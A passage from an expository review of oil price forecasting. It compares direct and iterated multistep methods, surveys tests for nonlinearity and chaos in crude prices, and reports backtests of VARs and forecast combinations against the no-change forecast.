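If the one-month model is correct, iterating it should forecast better, because iteration estimates a few coefficients from hundreds of monthly changes. If the model is wrong, direct forecasting can correct the error. Suppose the gap between the oil price and its long-run level, measured in logs, has two parts of equal variance, one with a half-life of six months and the other of five years. A forecaster who sees only their sum and uses one lag would find that 94% of the gap remains after a month. Iterated 60 times, this leaves 2%. On average 25% actually remains,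 because by then the fast part has gone and the slow part has halved. Both methods give the same forecast for next month, but with oil at $100 and a long-run level of $60, the iterated forecast for five years ahead is $61 and the direct one is $68.

Still, with unlimited data, direct forecasting would lower the MSPE at five years by only 5% in this example. With 40 years of data, the direct estimate of that 25% would have a standard error of roughly 25 percentage points, which is enough to cancel the gain.

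Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, question the usual view that iteration is inherently more biased. They show that for a linear model with two lags, any direct two-step forecast can be reproduced by iterating some one-step model. This may not help in practice, because a forecaster who minimizes one-month errors has no reason to choose that model. In the example above, a monthly survival rate of 97.7% would give the right answer at five years, but fitting the one-month data gives 94%. For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues find that iteration can reduce bias but make the estimates more variable. Their test on real data used a very small neural network and looked only two steps ahead. They also find that noisy measurements tend to favour direct forecasting. Brief price spikes may act like such noise when the aim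 is to forecast the long-run oil price.

The broadest evidence favours iterated forecasts. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, compared direct and iterated forecasts of 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. For most series, the forecasts began in 1979 and the models were re-estimated every month. The two methods were nearly equally accurate at three months, but at 24 months the MSPE of direct forecasts was on average 5% to 10% higher, depending on how the number of lags was chosen. Using the same 170 series, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, also found that iterated forecasts were the best overall among models that use only a series' own past, particularly at long horizons.

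The 35 series for prices, wages and money were an exception. With four lags, the direct forecasts' MSPE at 12 months was on average 13% lower than the iterated forecasts'. With 12 lags, the advantage disappeared. This fits the two-part example, in which a model with too few lags misses the slow component and a forecaster can fix that by either forecasting directly or adding lags. The result may not carry over to oil, because many of those series were consumer prices and wages, which move far more smoothly. In Xiong and colleagues' neural-network tests on weekly oil prices, the direct and multiple-output strategies were more accurate than iteration, but only at horizons of up to 24 weeks, and neither set of results extends to five years.

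### Eight separate five-year periods

Testing five-year forecasts directly would avoid all these extrapolations, but there are too few outcomes. The 40 years from 1986 to 2026 contain 480 months but only eight separate five-year periods. Someone tossing a coin would predict the direction of the price correctly in at least six of the eight periods about 14% of the time, so a forecaster would need seven to be reasonably convincing. If the first 20 years are used to estimate the model, only four periods remain, and someone tossing a coin would get all four right one time in 16.

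Researchers can make a new five-year forecast every month, which gives about 420 overlapping forecasts over the same 40 years. If the price is a random walk, the errors of no-change forecasts made j months apart have a correlation of 1 − j ÷ 60. That is 0.98 for neighbouring months and 0.5 for forecasts made 30 months apart. A researcher who ignores this correlation when testing whether forecasts are too low on average will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of about √60, or 7.7, so an average error that seems to be four standard errors from zero is really about half a standard error away.

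The usual corrections estimate these correlations from the same few periods, and at long horizons they tend to leave the standard errors too small. The extra forecasts also add little information. In a regression of five-year price changes on a predictor with a five-year half-life, such as the price gap itself, 40 years of monthly data are worth about ten separate observations, compared with the eight that non-overlapping five-year periods would provide. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, even found a larger small-sample bias in overlapping regressions than in non-overlapping ones, despite the greater number of observations.

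The effect of overlap is also easy to mistake for mean reversion. With true reversion, predictability is tiny at one month and substantial at five years. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, show that a slow-moving predictor with no forecasting power can produce a similar pattern. Its estimated coefficient and R², the share of variance that the regression appears to explain, both rise roughly in proportion to the horizon. If the proportion were exact, a chance R² of 0.4% at one month would become 24% at five years. A regression that fits better at longer horizons is therefore weak evidence that oil prices are predictable. A backtest is a stricter test, but at a five-year horizon there are only a handful of separate periods in which it could expose a chance relationship.

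## Statistical tests for nonlinearity and chaos in oil prices

The forecasting models described so far are mostly linear, so if the gap between the log price and its long-run level doubles, the predicted correction doubles too. If oil prices follow a more complicated rule, linear tests could miss the pattern and suggest a random walk. Since the late 1990s economists have looked for such patterns with tests borrowed largely from physics. Most of these studies use daily prices, which provide thousands of observations instead of a few five-year periods.

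### Dependence, nonlinearity and chaos

Studies in this field often conflate the claims that returns (daily changes in the log price) are not independent, that their dynamics are nonlinear, and that they are chaotic.

Returns are dependent if past returns help predict anything about the next one, even just its likely size. One way to check is to shuffle the returns into random order many times, which destroys any dependence, and compare the real series with the shuffled ones. *Testing the weak-form efficiency of the WTI crude oil futures market* (2012) did this for 1983 to 2012, using a measure of long memory (correlations that persist over long spans). Over the whole period, the real series did not differ detectably from the shuffled ones, but long memory did appear in shorter stretches that included the Gulf War. Because the measure captures only correlations, it can miss other kinds of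 dependence.

Dependence is nonlinear when no weighted sum of past returns captures it. The most familiar case is changing volatility, in which large moves in the oil price, up or down, tend to follow other large moves. Yesterday's return therefore helps predict the size of today's return but not its direction.

Chaos is a much stronger claim. A fixed rule produces every value, with no random shocks, but the output looks random because tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. A standard example is the logistic map:

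x(t+1) = 4 × x(t) × (1 − x(t))

Starting from 0.300, the next three values are 0.840, 0.538 and 0.994. Starting from 0.301, they are 0.842, 0.533 and 0.996. After eight steps, the two paths are at 0.45 and 0.72. Successive values are uncorrelated, so a linear regression could not predict the next value, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate it exactly.

A chaotic series is always nonlinear, and a nonlinear one is always dependent, but neither statement holds in reverse.

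### How far ahead chaos would allow forecasts

Suppose a forecaster knows the rule behind a chaotic oil price but measures the starting point with a small error. If errors grow at a rate λ per day, then

usable horizon = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error).

With a hypothetical Lyapunov exponent (λ) of 0.05 per day, an initial error of 0.1% would grow to 10% in 92 days. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately would add only 46 days. Exchanges quote crude to the cent, which is a precision of about 0.014% when oil costs $70 a barrel. Even if the price were the only variable that mattered, that precision would give a horizon of 131 days. Forecasting five years ahead to within 10% would require knowing the starting point to better than one part in 10^40.

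A model could therefore be almost perfect one day ahead and useless for deciding whether to develop an oil field. The long-run average of a chaotic series can still be predictable. The logistic map averages 0.5 over many steps from almost any starting point, although predicting its value after 100 steps requires knowing the starting point to about 30 decimal places. If the real oil price moved chaotically within a fixed range, a forecaster could predict its average. Using that average as the price forecast at long horizons would give about half the MSPE of a no-change forecast, the same limit as for a mean-reverting price.

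However, researchers mostly test returns, and chaotic returns would not keep the price in a fixed range, because the log price is the running total of its returns. For example, the running total of the logistic map's deviations from 0.5 wanders like a random walk. Chaos in returns could therefore help with short forecasts but leave the long-run price as uncertain as before.

### The BDS test and changing volatility

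Most of these studies begin with the BDS test, which takes its name from the economists William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman. It checks whether similar stretches of the past recur more often than they would by chance:

1. Regress returns on their own recent values and keep the residuals, which removes linear dependence.
2. Count two residuals as close if they differ by less than a chosen distance, often one standard deviation. C(1) is the share of all pairs that are close.
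3. Do the same for runs of m residuals. Two runs are close if each residual in one is close to its counterpart in the other. C(m) is the share of pairs of runs that are close.
4. Independent residuals would make C(m) roughly equal to C(1) to the power m. Divide the difference between the two by its standard error. A result beyond about 2 in either direction is evidence against independence.

With independent, normally distributed residuals and a distance of one standard deviation, about 52% of single pairs and 27% of two-day runs are close.

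Changing volatility alone can make the test reject independence. A hypothetical market might spend half its time in long calm spells, when daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, and half in turbulent ones, when it is 3%, with the direction of each move decided by a coin toss. If returns were independent, 34% of pairs of two-day runs would be close, but the actual share is 37% because calm days tend to follow calm days. With several thousand returns, the test would overwhelmingly reject independence, but the result would not help predict whether the price will rise.

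This seems to be most of what researchers have found in crude. Matilla-García (2006), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Energy Futures*, applied an extended BDS test, which also compares returns several days apart, to 3,892 daily prices of crude futures from April 1990 to October 2005. After he removed linear dependence, the 25 statistics ranged from 7.2 to 19.1, far beyond the 1% critical value of 2.6. He then fitted a GARCH model, in which today's variance h depends on yesterday's squared shock and yesterday's variance:

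h(t) = ω + α × e(t−1)² + β × h(t−1)

After he divided the residuals by the volatility that this model predicted, the statistics fell to between −1.1 and 1.9. He writes that the test still fully rejects independence for crude, but none of the 25 values in his table is significant at the 5% level. The usual critical values are too strict for GARCH residuals, so some weak dependence may remain. In *Chaos in oil prices?* (2001), Bahram Adrangi and colleagues had similarly found strong nonlinear dependence in crude, heating oil and petrol futures, and models of changing volatility and seasonal patterns generally explained it.

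Matilla-García also used a test by Melvin Hinich to check whether expected returns, as opposed to their volatility, depend nonlinearly on the past. Nonlinearity helps forecast the price, and not just its volatility, only if it is present in expected returns. The test did not reject linearity for any of his three fuels, with p-values between 0.28 and 0.37, but it can miss some nonlinear rules because it uses only products of three returns.

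### Rebuilding a system from its past prices

A rejection of independence cannot distinguish chaos from changing volatility, so researchers turn to tests of the system behind the prices. That system may involve inventories, drilling, expectations and much else that they don't observe. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that past values of a single variable can stand in for the missing ones, provided the system is deterministic. A single photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not its direction, for instance, while two photographs in quick succession show both. For oil, the reconstructed state on day t is a list of m returns at intervals of τ days:

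state(t) = (z(t), z(t−τ), z(t−2τ), …, z(t−(m−1)τ)).

The researcher has to choose both τ, the spacing between entries, and m, the length of the list. If τ is too short, adjacent entries may contain nearly the same information; if it is too long, they may be unrelated. Researchers choose m by looking for "false neighbours", states that seem close only because the list is too short and that move apart when another lag is added. They lengthen the list until few remain. Matilla-García chose six lags, five days apart. In *Replication in Energy Markets*, Mastroeni and Vellucci (2022) chose 11 lags, four days apart, for front-month crude futures.

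The **correlation dimension** describes how much of this reconstructed space the states fill. If they all lie on a surface, halving the distance within which two states count as close leaves a quarter of the close pairs, however many lags the states contain. Random returns fill the whole space, so with ten lags the same halving leaves about one close pair in a thousand. Researchers therefore increase the number of lags, m, and check whether the estimated dimension levels off. Barkoulas, Chakraborty and Ouandlous (2012), in *A Metric and Topological Analysis of Determinism*, found that it did not level off for crude spot prices.

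The **largest Lyapunov exponent** is the λ in the horizon formula. One common way to estimate it is to find each state's nearest neighbour, follow both forward in time, and measure how fast the average logarithm of the distance between them grows. However, this method also produces positive exponents for random data. For example, suppose returns are independent and normally distributed. If the returns on two dates differ by 0.2 standard deviations, those on the following days will differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the distance grows more than fivefold in a day even though the returns are random.

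Another method fits a smooth function to the data and calculates from its slopes whether small differences would grow. Random data tend to give a negative exponent with this method, because past returns barely affect the fitted forecast, so the two methods can give opposite signs for the same random series. In 2009, Catherine Kyrtsou and colleagues used neural networks as the fitted function and found negative exponents for crude and four other fuels.

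A price can have a negative Lyapunov exponent and still be predictable over long horizons, so evidence against chaos is not evidence against long-run predictability. For the mean-reverting price with a five-year half-life, the exponent is ln 0.9885, or about −0.012 a month, because two paths that receive the same shocks slowly converge. For a random walk, the exponent is zero.

A **recurrence plot** is a square grid with dates along both axes and a mark at each pair of dates on which the system's reconstructed states are close. Marks form diagonal lines where the system retraces an earlier part of its path, solid blocks where it barely moves, and isolated dots where similarities are accidental. Barkoulas and colleagues found that crude prices lacked the recurrence expected of a chaotic system. Volatility clustering explained the pattern in their plot adequately but not completely.

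### Surrogate data

A test statistic for oil prices is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be for random data. Researchers create artificial series, or surrogates, that are random but share chosen features of the real returns, such as their distribution and correlations. They run the same test on the real and surrogate series.

Matilla-García tested crude oil for deterministic structure with a method by Daniel Kaplan, which rests on the idea that a smooth deterministic rule sends nearby states to nearby outcomes. Its statistic K is the average distance between the outcomes of almost identical states, and it should be close to zero for a deterministic system. With two to five lags, K for crude was between 0.012 and 0.021, against an average of 0.027 to 0.029 for 20 surrogate series generated by a linear random process. He rejected a linear random process for every number of lags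 except three. Changing volatility could also explain the low values of K, since almost identical states come disproportionately from calm periods, and small returns tend to follow them.

He therefore repeated the test with surrogates from his GARCH model. Their K averaged about 0.11, roughly five to nine times the value for crude, and he concluded that changing volatility was not the explanation. The comparison looks flawed because the GARCH surrogates seem to have been around four times as volatile as real crude. For independent normal returns, K is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. Crude returns had a standard deviation of 0.024, which gives a K of 0.027, exactly the value for the linear surrogates. A K of 0.11 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the coefficients he printed for the GARCH model imply much the same. Crude returns would have had a lower K than such surrogates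 whether or not crude returns were deterministic.

His test for chaos instead checked whether the estimated Lyapunov exponent rose with sample size. As a random series gets longer, each state's nearest neighbour gets closer and the estimate tends to keep rising, whereas in a chaotic system it should stabilise. He estimated the exponent on samples of increasing length, averaging over 100 resampled series at each length. For crude, it rose at all five settings with one-day intervals, so he rejected chaos at those settings. He failed to reject it only with his preferred choice of six lags, five days apart.

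That is weak evidence, because chaos was the test's null hypothesis, and failing to reject it does not establish it. The estimate at this setting was also falling significantly as the sample grew, when it should have levelled off. With the same six lags and five-day interval, his BDS statistic for volatility-adjusted crude returns was only 1.0, too low to reject independence. A chaotic series cannot be independent, so clear chaos should have shown up in the BDS test too.

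### Evidence for and against chaos in oil

The best-known positive result before Matilla-García's came from Epaminondas Panas and Vassilia Ninni, who reported strong evidence of chaos in the prices of several refined products in *Are oil markets chaotic?* (2000). They had only 1,161 daily prices for each product. A rule of thumb by the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle implies that a Lyapunov exponent can be estimated only if the system's number of dimensions is at most about the base-10 logarithm of the number of observations, or about three here. Eleven lags for crude would suggest a system with at least five dimensions, which would require some 100,000 observations, or 400 years of trading days. Noise raises the apparent number of lags, though, so the true system may have fewer dimensions. *A Test for Chaos in Futures Oil Market* also reported chaos from a short sample, covering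 1996 to 1999.

Dakhlaoui and Aloui, in *The US oil spot market*, found temporary chaos during the energy crisis of 1990–91 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, but none that persisted over their full sample. False positives are most likely in periods like these, because each crisis contains perhaps 500 trading days and volatility changed abruptly in both. Even if the result is right, it would help only with short-term forecasts made during a crisis.

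Later studies of crude have mostly found little or no evidence of chaos. Gencer and Unal (2016), in *Testing Non-Linear Dynamics, Long Memory and Chaotic Behaviour of Energy Commodities*, found strong nonlinearity but little or no sign of chaos. Lahmiri (2017), in *A study on chaos in crude oil markets*, found no chaos in the prices or returns of Brent or WTI before or after the 2008 crisis, but strong evidence of chaos in their volatility after the crisis. Researchers can't observe volatility directly and must calculate it from returns, and Mastroeni and Vellucci (2016), in *"Butterfly Effect" vs Chaos in Energy Futures Markets*, warn that transforming data before a test can create a false indication of chaos. Even if volatility is chaotic, that would limit forecasts of the size of price moves and wouldn't help predict their direction.

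| Study | Prices and period | Main tests | Finding on chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panas and Ninni | Refined products in Rotterdam and the Mediterranean, daily, 1994–98 | BDS, correlation dimension, entropy, Lyapunov exponent | Strong evidence in several products |
| Adrangi and colleagues | Crude, heating oil and petrol futures, daily, from the early 1980s | BDS, correlation dimension, entropy | None |
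| Matilla-García | Crude futures, daily, 1990–2005 | BDS, surrogates, stability of the Lyapunov exponent | Rejected at five settings out of six |
| Kyrtsou and colleagues | Crude and four other fuels, daily, 1994–2008 | Lyapunov exponent | None |
| Barkoulas and colleagues | Crude spot, daily, 1985–2011 | Correlation dimension, Lyapunov exponent, recurrence plots | None |
| Dakhlaoui and Aloui | US crude spot, 1986–2008 | BDS, rescaled range, Lyapunov exponent | Temporary, during two crises |
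| Gencer and Unal | Crude and three other fuels, daily, 2010–15 | Lyapunov exponent, correlation dimension | Weak or none |
| Lahmiri | Brent and WTI, before and after the 2008 crisis | Lyapunov exponent | None in prices or returns; present in volatility after the crisis |

The entropy in the table measures how quickly a system produces new information. In theory it is zero for regular motion, positive but finite for chaos, and infinite for random data.

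### How the same prices can give opposite answers

Two 2016 papers by Loretta Mastroeni and Pierluigi Vellucci, who study energy markets at Roma Tre University, clearly illustrate how much the choice of settings matters. Both papers analysed the same 8,825 daily prices of heating oil futures, using a Lyapunov exponent and a determinism coefficient, which is meant to be 1 for a deterministic system and 0 for a random walk. To calculate the coefficient, Mastroeni and Vellucci divided the reconstructed space into boxes and checked whether the series always moved through each box in the same direction.

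*"Butterfly Effect" vs Chaos in Energy Futures Markets* uses two or three lags and reports a coefficient of at most 0.54 for heating oil, which it describes as too low for strong evidence of chaos. *"Chaos" in energy and commodity markets* (Mastroeni and Vellucci, 2016) uses returns and nine lags. The coefficient rises to 0.88, and the paper concludes that energy and commodity prices come from a deterministic system. The Lyapunov exponent is positive in both papers, but it falls from above 2 in the best cases to about 0.1. If both exponents are rates per trading day, an initial error of 0.1% would reach 10% in about two days at the first rate and 47 days at the second.

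The larger number of lags may explain much of the higher coefficient. The second paper describes a grid with 25 intervals along each axis, which for nine lags makes 3.8 trillion boxes for fewer than 9,000 observations. Most boxes that the series enters would be visited only once, and a single visit is always consistent with itself. The method is supposed to correct for this by comparing each box with a random walk, but it needs repeated visits to do so.

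Mastroeni and Vellucci also object to how economists define chaos. Under a widely used definition by the mathematician Robert Devaney, a chaotic system must be sensitive to its starting point, impossible to split into separate parts, and full of repeating paths that come arbitrarily close to every state. The oil studies test only for sensitivity, which does not by itself make a system chaotic. In a savings account earning 5% interest, for example, the difference between two balances grows exponentially, so the Lyapunov exponent is positive, but the account is neither chaotic nor hard to forecast.

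Mastroeni, Vellucci and Naldi (2019), in *A reappraisal of the chaotic paradigm for energy commodity prices*, concluded that earlier researchers had heavily underestimated noise, and that chaotic and random features coexist. They also found that regular periods gave way to chaotic ones, which they suggested might explain price bubbles. In their 2022 replication study, Mastroeni and Vellucci estimated the noise level at 57.9% for front-month crude and 40.1% for natural gas. The Lyapunov exponent was −0.68 for crude and +0.14 for gas. Gas would count as chaotic by the usual criterion of a positive exponent, but only 22% of the points in its recurrence plot lay on diagonal lines of at least ten steps. They interpreted this as a sign of a very large random component.

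Their warning about positive exponents is convincing, but the case for coexistence is weaker, at least for crude. Their method of estimating noise assumes that prices consist of a deterministic system plus normally distributed noise, so a figure of 57.9% doesn't show that the remainder is deterministic. The negative exponent for crude is also evidence against chaos. Their model treats noise as something added to the system's output, like an error in a thermometer reading, but oil shocks affect the system itself. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the shock changed supply, and later prices followed from that change rather than from a path that had continued undisturbed.

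In *Wavelet entropy and complexity–entropy curves approach for energy commodity price predictability*, Mastroeni, Mazzoccoli and Vellucci (2024) later turned to measuring how predictable energy prices are, which avoids having to classify a price as either chaotic or random. Their methods give more weight to rare events and spikes.

### Whether nonlinear models forecast better

A common argument for using neural networks is that if returns are nonlinear, a flexible model might forecast them better than a linear one. *Forecasting Nonlinear Crude Oil Futures Prices* (Moshiri and Foroutan, 2006) tested daily futures prices from 1983 to 2003, found complex nonlinear dynamics, and fitted a neural network. The network forecast more accurately than an ARIMA model, which uses linear combinations of past prices and errors, and a GARCH model. Mastroeni and Vellucci count the paper as evidence against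 chaos, so its forecasting result does not depend on chaos. But GARCH is designed to predict volatility, and a model can beat both ARIMA and GARCH without beating the no-change forecast.

Matilla-García's forecasts show how much the benchmark matters. He used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate equations, keeps those that fit best, and combines and alters them over many generations. The winning equation forecast the last 92 daily returns of crude significantly more accurately than a GARCH model and a "naïve" forecast. However, his naïve forecast was that the next *return* would equal today's, so after a 3% rise it predicted another 3% rise. If returns are independent with an average of zero, the no-change forecast of the price, which predicts a return of zero, has half the MSPE of his naïve one. His result against GARCH is more interesting, but it covers only about four months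 of one-day forecasts, and he wrote that it did not establish that genetic algorithms are superior.

Nonlinearity is more clearly useful for forecasting the range of possible prices. In Matilla-García's GARCH estimates for crude, α and β add up to 0.991, so an unusual level of variance takes about 77 trading days to return halfway to normal. (Because the published coefficients are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 170 days.) If the variance of daily returns were now four times its normal level, the model's forecast range for the price a month ahead would be 93% wider than usual. The range for the price five years ahead would be only 12% wider, and its centre would not move.

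## Backtests of economic and statistical models against the no-change forecast

Most economists have tried to predict oil prices using more than past prices, including interest rates, exchange rates, other commodity prices, oil stocks and the state of the world economy. Alquist and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of this kind. For the three-month horizon alone, they compared 17 other forecasts with the no-change forecast.

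### One month to one year: the nominal price

Their first backtest covers end-of-month nominal WTI prices from January 1991 to December 2009. The typical error of the no-change forecast (the square root of its MSPE) was $4.50 at one month, $9.80 at three months and $17.40 at one year. The table gives MSPE ratios for the main alternatives, excluding futures prices and surveys.

| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
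|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest month's oil price growth | 1.397 | 2.325 | 8.580 | 179.8 |
| Repeat the oil price growth of the past h months | 1.397 | 1.678 | 2.225 | 3.746 |
| Add the average growth of the sample so far | 1.006 | 1.032 | 1.057 | 1.093 |
| Hotelling's rule (add the interest rate) | – | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| Repeat the Australian dollar's latest monthly change | 0.865 | 0.811 | 1.071 | 1.678 |
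| Repeat the Canadian dollar's latest monthly change | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.966 | 1.144 |
| Add the past h months' change in raw-material prices | 0.913 | 0.782 | 1.055 | 1.035 |
| Add the past h months' change in metal prices | 1.031 | 0.750 | 1.219 | 1.278 |

Extrapolating growth produced very inaccurate forecasts. The ratio of 179.8 at 12 months means a typical error of about $233 a barrel. Averaging growth over the whole sample was much more accurate, but still less accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon.

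Hotelling's rule was about as accurate as the no-change forecast, because the two forecasts hardly differ over a year. At an interest rate of 4%, the rule raises a $70 forecast by $2.80, which is small compared with a typical error of $17.

Exchange rates gave more promising results, but these depended so much on the country and the formula that they are hard to rely on. Australia, Canada and South Africa export commodities, so traders who expect higher commodity prices may bid up their currencies first. All three exchange rates helped to predict oil prices when Alquist and colleagues fitted models to the whole period since 1973. In the backtest, the Australian dollar lowered the MSPE by 19% at three months, but the p-value was 0.17, and at a year the same rule did far worse than the no-change forecast. A version that used the currency's change over the past h months significantly lowered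 the MSPE, by about 13% for the Australian dollar at horizons up to three months and 7% for the Canadian dollar up to six.

The clearest success came from the prices of industrial raw materials other than oil:

forecast of S(t+h) = S(t) × (1 + change in the raw-material index over the past h months)

If the index has risen 6% in three months and oil costs $70, the forecast for three months ahead is $74.20. This rule lowered the MSPE relative to the no-change forecast by 9% at one month and 22% at three. An index of metals alone lowered it by 25% at three months, cutting the typical error from $9.80 to about $8.50, but did not beat no change at one month. By six months both versions were worse than no change.

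Among 17 methods, about one should pass a 5% significance test by luck. Two passed at three months, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.013, but they are closely related, since one uses metal prices and the other a broader index of industrial raw materials. Still, the broader index also passed at one month, and its success has a plausible explanation. When world industry expands, it needs more copper and more oil, and the added demand seems to affect the oil price with a delay. Alquist and colleagues warn that the rule should do less well when something other than global demand moves oil prices. For example, metal prices would hardly have predicted the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

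### Vector autoregressions and the real price

A forecaster can also model world demand and supply directly. The usual tool is a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of regressions in which the past values of several variables help to predict each of them. The main version has four variables: growth in world oil production, Kilian's index of global economic activity, the log of the real oil price, and the change in world crude stocks. (Only the United States publishes monthly crude stocks, so economists scale up the American figure.) The VAR makes a forecast in four steps:

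1. Regress each variable on the last 12 months of all four.
2. Put the latest 12 months of data into these equations to forecast all four variables for next month.
3. Treat those forecasts as data and repeat until the horizon is reached.
4. Convert the log price back into dollars.

A simple example shows what economic activity adds to the forecast and why its effect fades. Suppose 95% of any gap between the oil price and its long-run level remains after each month, 90% of any gap in economic activity remains, and the oil price also rises each month by a tenth of the activity gap. If activity is 10% above normal and oil is at its long-run level, the forecast oil price is 1% higher than today's in a month, 5% higher in a year and less than 1% higher in five years. By then the effect of activity has worn off, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated long-run level.

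Alquist and colleagues tested such models on the real cost of imported crude to US refiners from December 1991 to August 2009. These are the MSPE ratios:

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past oil prices only, 12 lags | 0.849 | 0.921 | 0.969 | 1.022 |
| Four-variable VAR, 12 lags | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.940 | 0.985 |
| The same without crude stocks | 0.876 | 0.960 | 1.011 | 1.055 |
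| The same without oil production | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| Four-variable VAR, 24 lags | 0.961 | 1.081 | 1.298 | 1.415 |
| The same, coefficients shrunk towards zero | 0.801 | 0.883 | 0.993 | 1.059 |

Most of the gain at one month comes from past oil prices, and the other variables add much only at three months. Production adds nothing, and crude stocks seem to matter most. The role of stocks fits the theory of storage, since a rise in stocks may reflect traders' expectations of higher prices.

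The 24-lag results show how much estimation error can reduce forecast accuracy. Each equation has 97 coefficients, compared with 49 for 12 lags, and the first forecasts were based on only about 200 months of data. By the rough k/n rule, estimation would have raised the error variance at the start of the test by nearly half with 24 lags and about a quarter with 12. Shrinking the coefficients, which means pulling them towards zero unless the data strongly support them, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

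The real WTI price was harder to forecast. The 12-lag VAR's ratios were 0.896 at one month, 0.843 at three and 0.988 at six, while models that used only past prices improved on the no-change forecast by at most about 5%. With 24 lags, the VAR's squared errors at one month were 11% larger than those of the no-change forecast, yet the significance test gave a p-value of 0.006 in the VAR's favour. The paper warns of this flaw in such tests.

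These backtests also used data that nobody had at the time. The refiners' cost is published about three months late, world production four months late and data on stocks five months late, and agencies then revise many of the figures. Baumeister and Kilian (2011), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, used old issues of the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* to reconstruct what a forecaster could have seen in each month from January 1991 to December 2010. They filled gaps in the latest months with estimates and scored forecasts for January 1992 to June 2010.

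The best methods still lowered the MSPE by up to 25% at one month and 24% at three. The two figures probably belong to different methods, since Alquist and colleagues, who describe the same exercise, put the largest gain from an unrestricted VAR at 25% at one month but only 9% at three. The 24% most likely comes from raw-material prices. With fully revised data, some VARs would have gained 33% at one month, and nearly all of the difference came from knowing the refiners' cost itself sooner and more accurately. For WTI, which traders can see at once, real-time and revised data gave almost the same results. (Both series are monthly averages, which can inflate such gains.)

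Beyond a year, the no-change forecast usually had the lower MSPE. Alquist and colleagues conclude that it is generally the best forecast of the real price beyond one or two years, but they tested forecasts of the real price only up to 12 months ahead. For longer horizons, they rely on their judgement that VARs are unsuitable for extrapolating that far, which seems right but does not rule out other models.

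VARs can also be used to estimate how the price would change under a given scenario. Alquist and colleagues took a model estimated on data up to August 2009, added assumptions that separate supply shocks from demand shocks, and ran three hypothetical scenarios. A sudden 20% rise in US oil production, equal to 1.5% of world output, barely changed the forecast. A repeat of the 2007–08 demand surge raised the price by about 50% at its peak in early 2011, and a speculative rush like that of 1979 temporarily raised it by up to 30%. A company planning an oil field may learn more from this range than from a single forecast, although the range is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

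### Combining forecasts up to two years ahead

No single model worked all the time. In *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2013), the VAR performed best around the 2008 recession, when world demand moved in long swings. At other times it was about as accurate as the no-change forecast. World economic activity can help forecast oil prices only if activity is itself predictable, and when the world economy stagnates, there is little movement in activity to predict.

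Their answer was to average six forecasts: the VAR, raw-material prices, futures prices, no change, and two models based on the prices of refined products. The reasoning behind the last two is that refiners will pay more for crude when petrol is expensive relative to it. The simpler model uses the gap between petrol and crude prices, and the other adds heating oil and lets the strength of each relationship drift over time. Each model's weight depends on its recent accuracy:

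weight of model k = (1 ÷ MSPE of k) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ MSPE over all models)

Four models with recent MSPEs of 50, 100, 100 and 200 would get weights of 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%. A model that starts to fail gets less weight, but its weight never falls to zero.

Baumeister and Kilian tested the combinations on data as they stood at the time, scoring forecasts for January 1992 to September 2012. The MSPE ratios for the real refiners' cost of imported crude were:

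| Combination | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, weights from the whole record so far | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.908 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| Six models, weights from the last 12 months | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| Four models, weights from the last 12 months | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.935 | 0.848 | 0.829 | 0.852 |

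The four-model version excludes the no-change forecast and the simpler petrol model. It beat the no-change forecast at every horizon tested, including for WTI, where the gains were 6% to 18%. Its two-year forecasts also had a lower cumulative MSPE than the no-change forecast at every point from 1997 onwards. This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast the real oil price one to two years ahead.

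The 15% gain at two years is probably overstated, though. A forecaster in 1992 could have computed the weights but could not have known that a 12-month window would work best, or which two models to drop. Baumeister and Kilian made those choices after comparing results over the whole test period. The first row of the table, which involves the least tuning, has a gain of only 4% at two years. The six models were also chosen because they had beaten the no-change forecast at some horizon in earlier tests, which covered much of the same period.

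Dropping the no-change forecast from the combination lowered the ratio by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points, depending on the horizon, though Baumeister and Kilian regard this improvement as a powerful argument against those who think oil prices can't be forecast. At two years, the combination's accuracy depends heavily on the model that uses both petrol and heating oil. Removing that model raises the six-model ratio from 0.858 to 0.959, but makes almost no difference at 18 months.

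The test period contains about ten separate two-year spans. The four-model combination predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time at the two-year horizon, which is significant at the 5% level under a test that allows for overlapping forecasts. If the ten spans were the only evidence, this would be like calling at least seven of ten coin tosses correctly, which happens by chance 17% of the time. Baumeister and Kilian also note that no existing test can establish whether the reductions in MSPE are significant, because the combination's weights keep changing.

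Simpler averages also do well. In *Are There Gains from Pooling Real-Time Oil Price Forecasts?*, Baumeister, Kilian and Lee found that an equal-weighted average of five leading models was more accurate than using one model for every horizon up to two years. The MSPE of the pooled forecasts was 3% to 29% lower than that of the no-change forecast. Equal weights leave less room for tuning, although someone still has to choose the five models.

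### Adding expected inflation

At five years, a very simple rule beat the no-change forecast of the nominal price. Alquist and colleagues raised today's oil price by the inflation rate that professional forecasters expected:

forecast of S(t+h) = S(t) × (1 + expected inflation over h)

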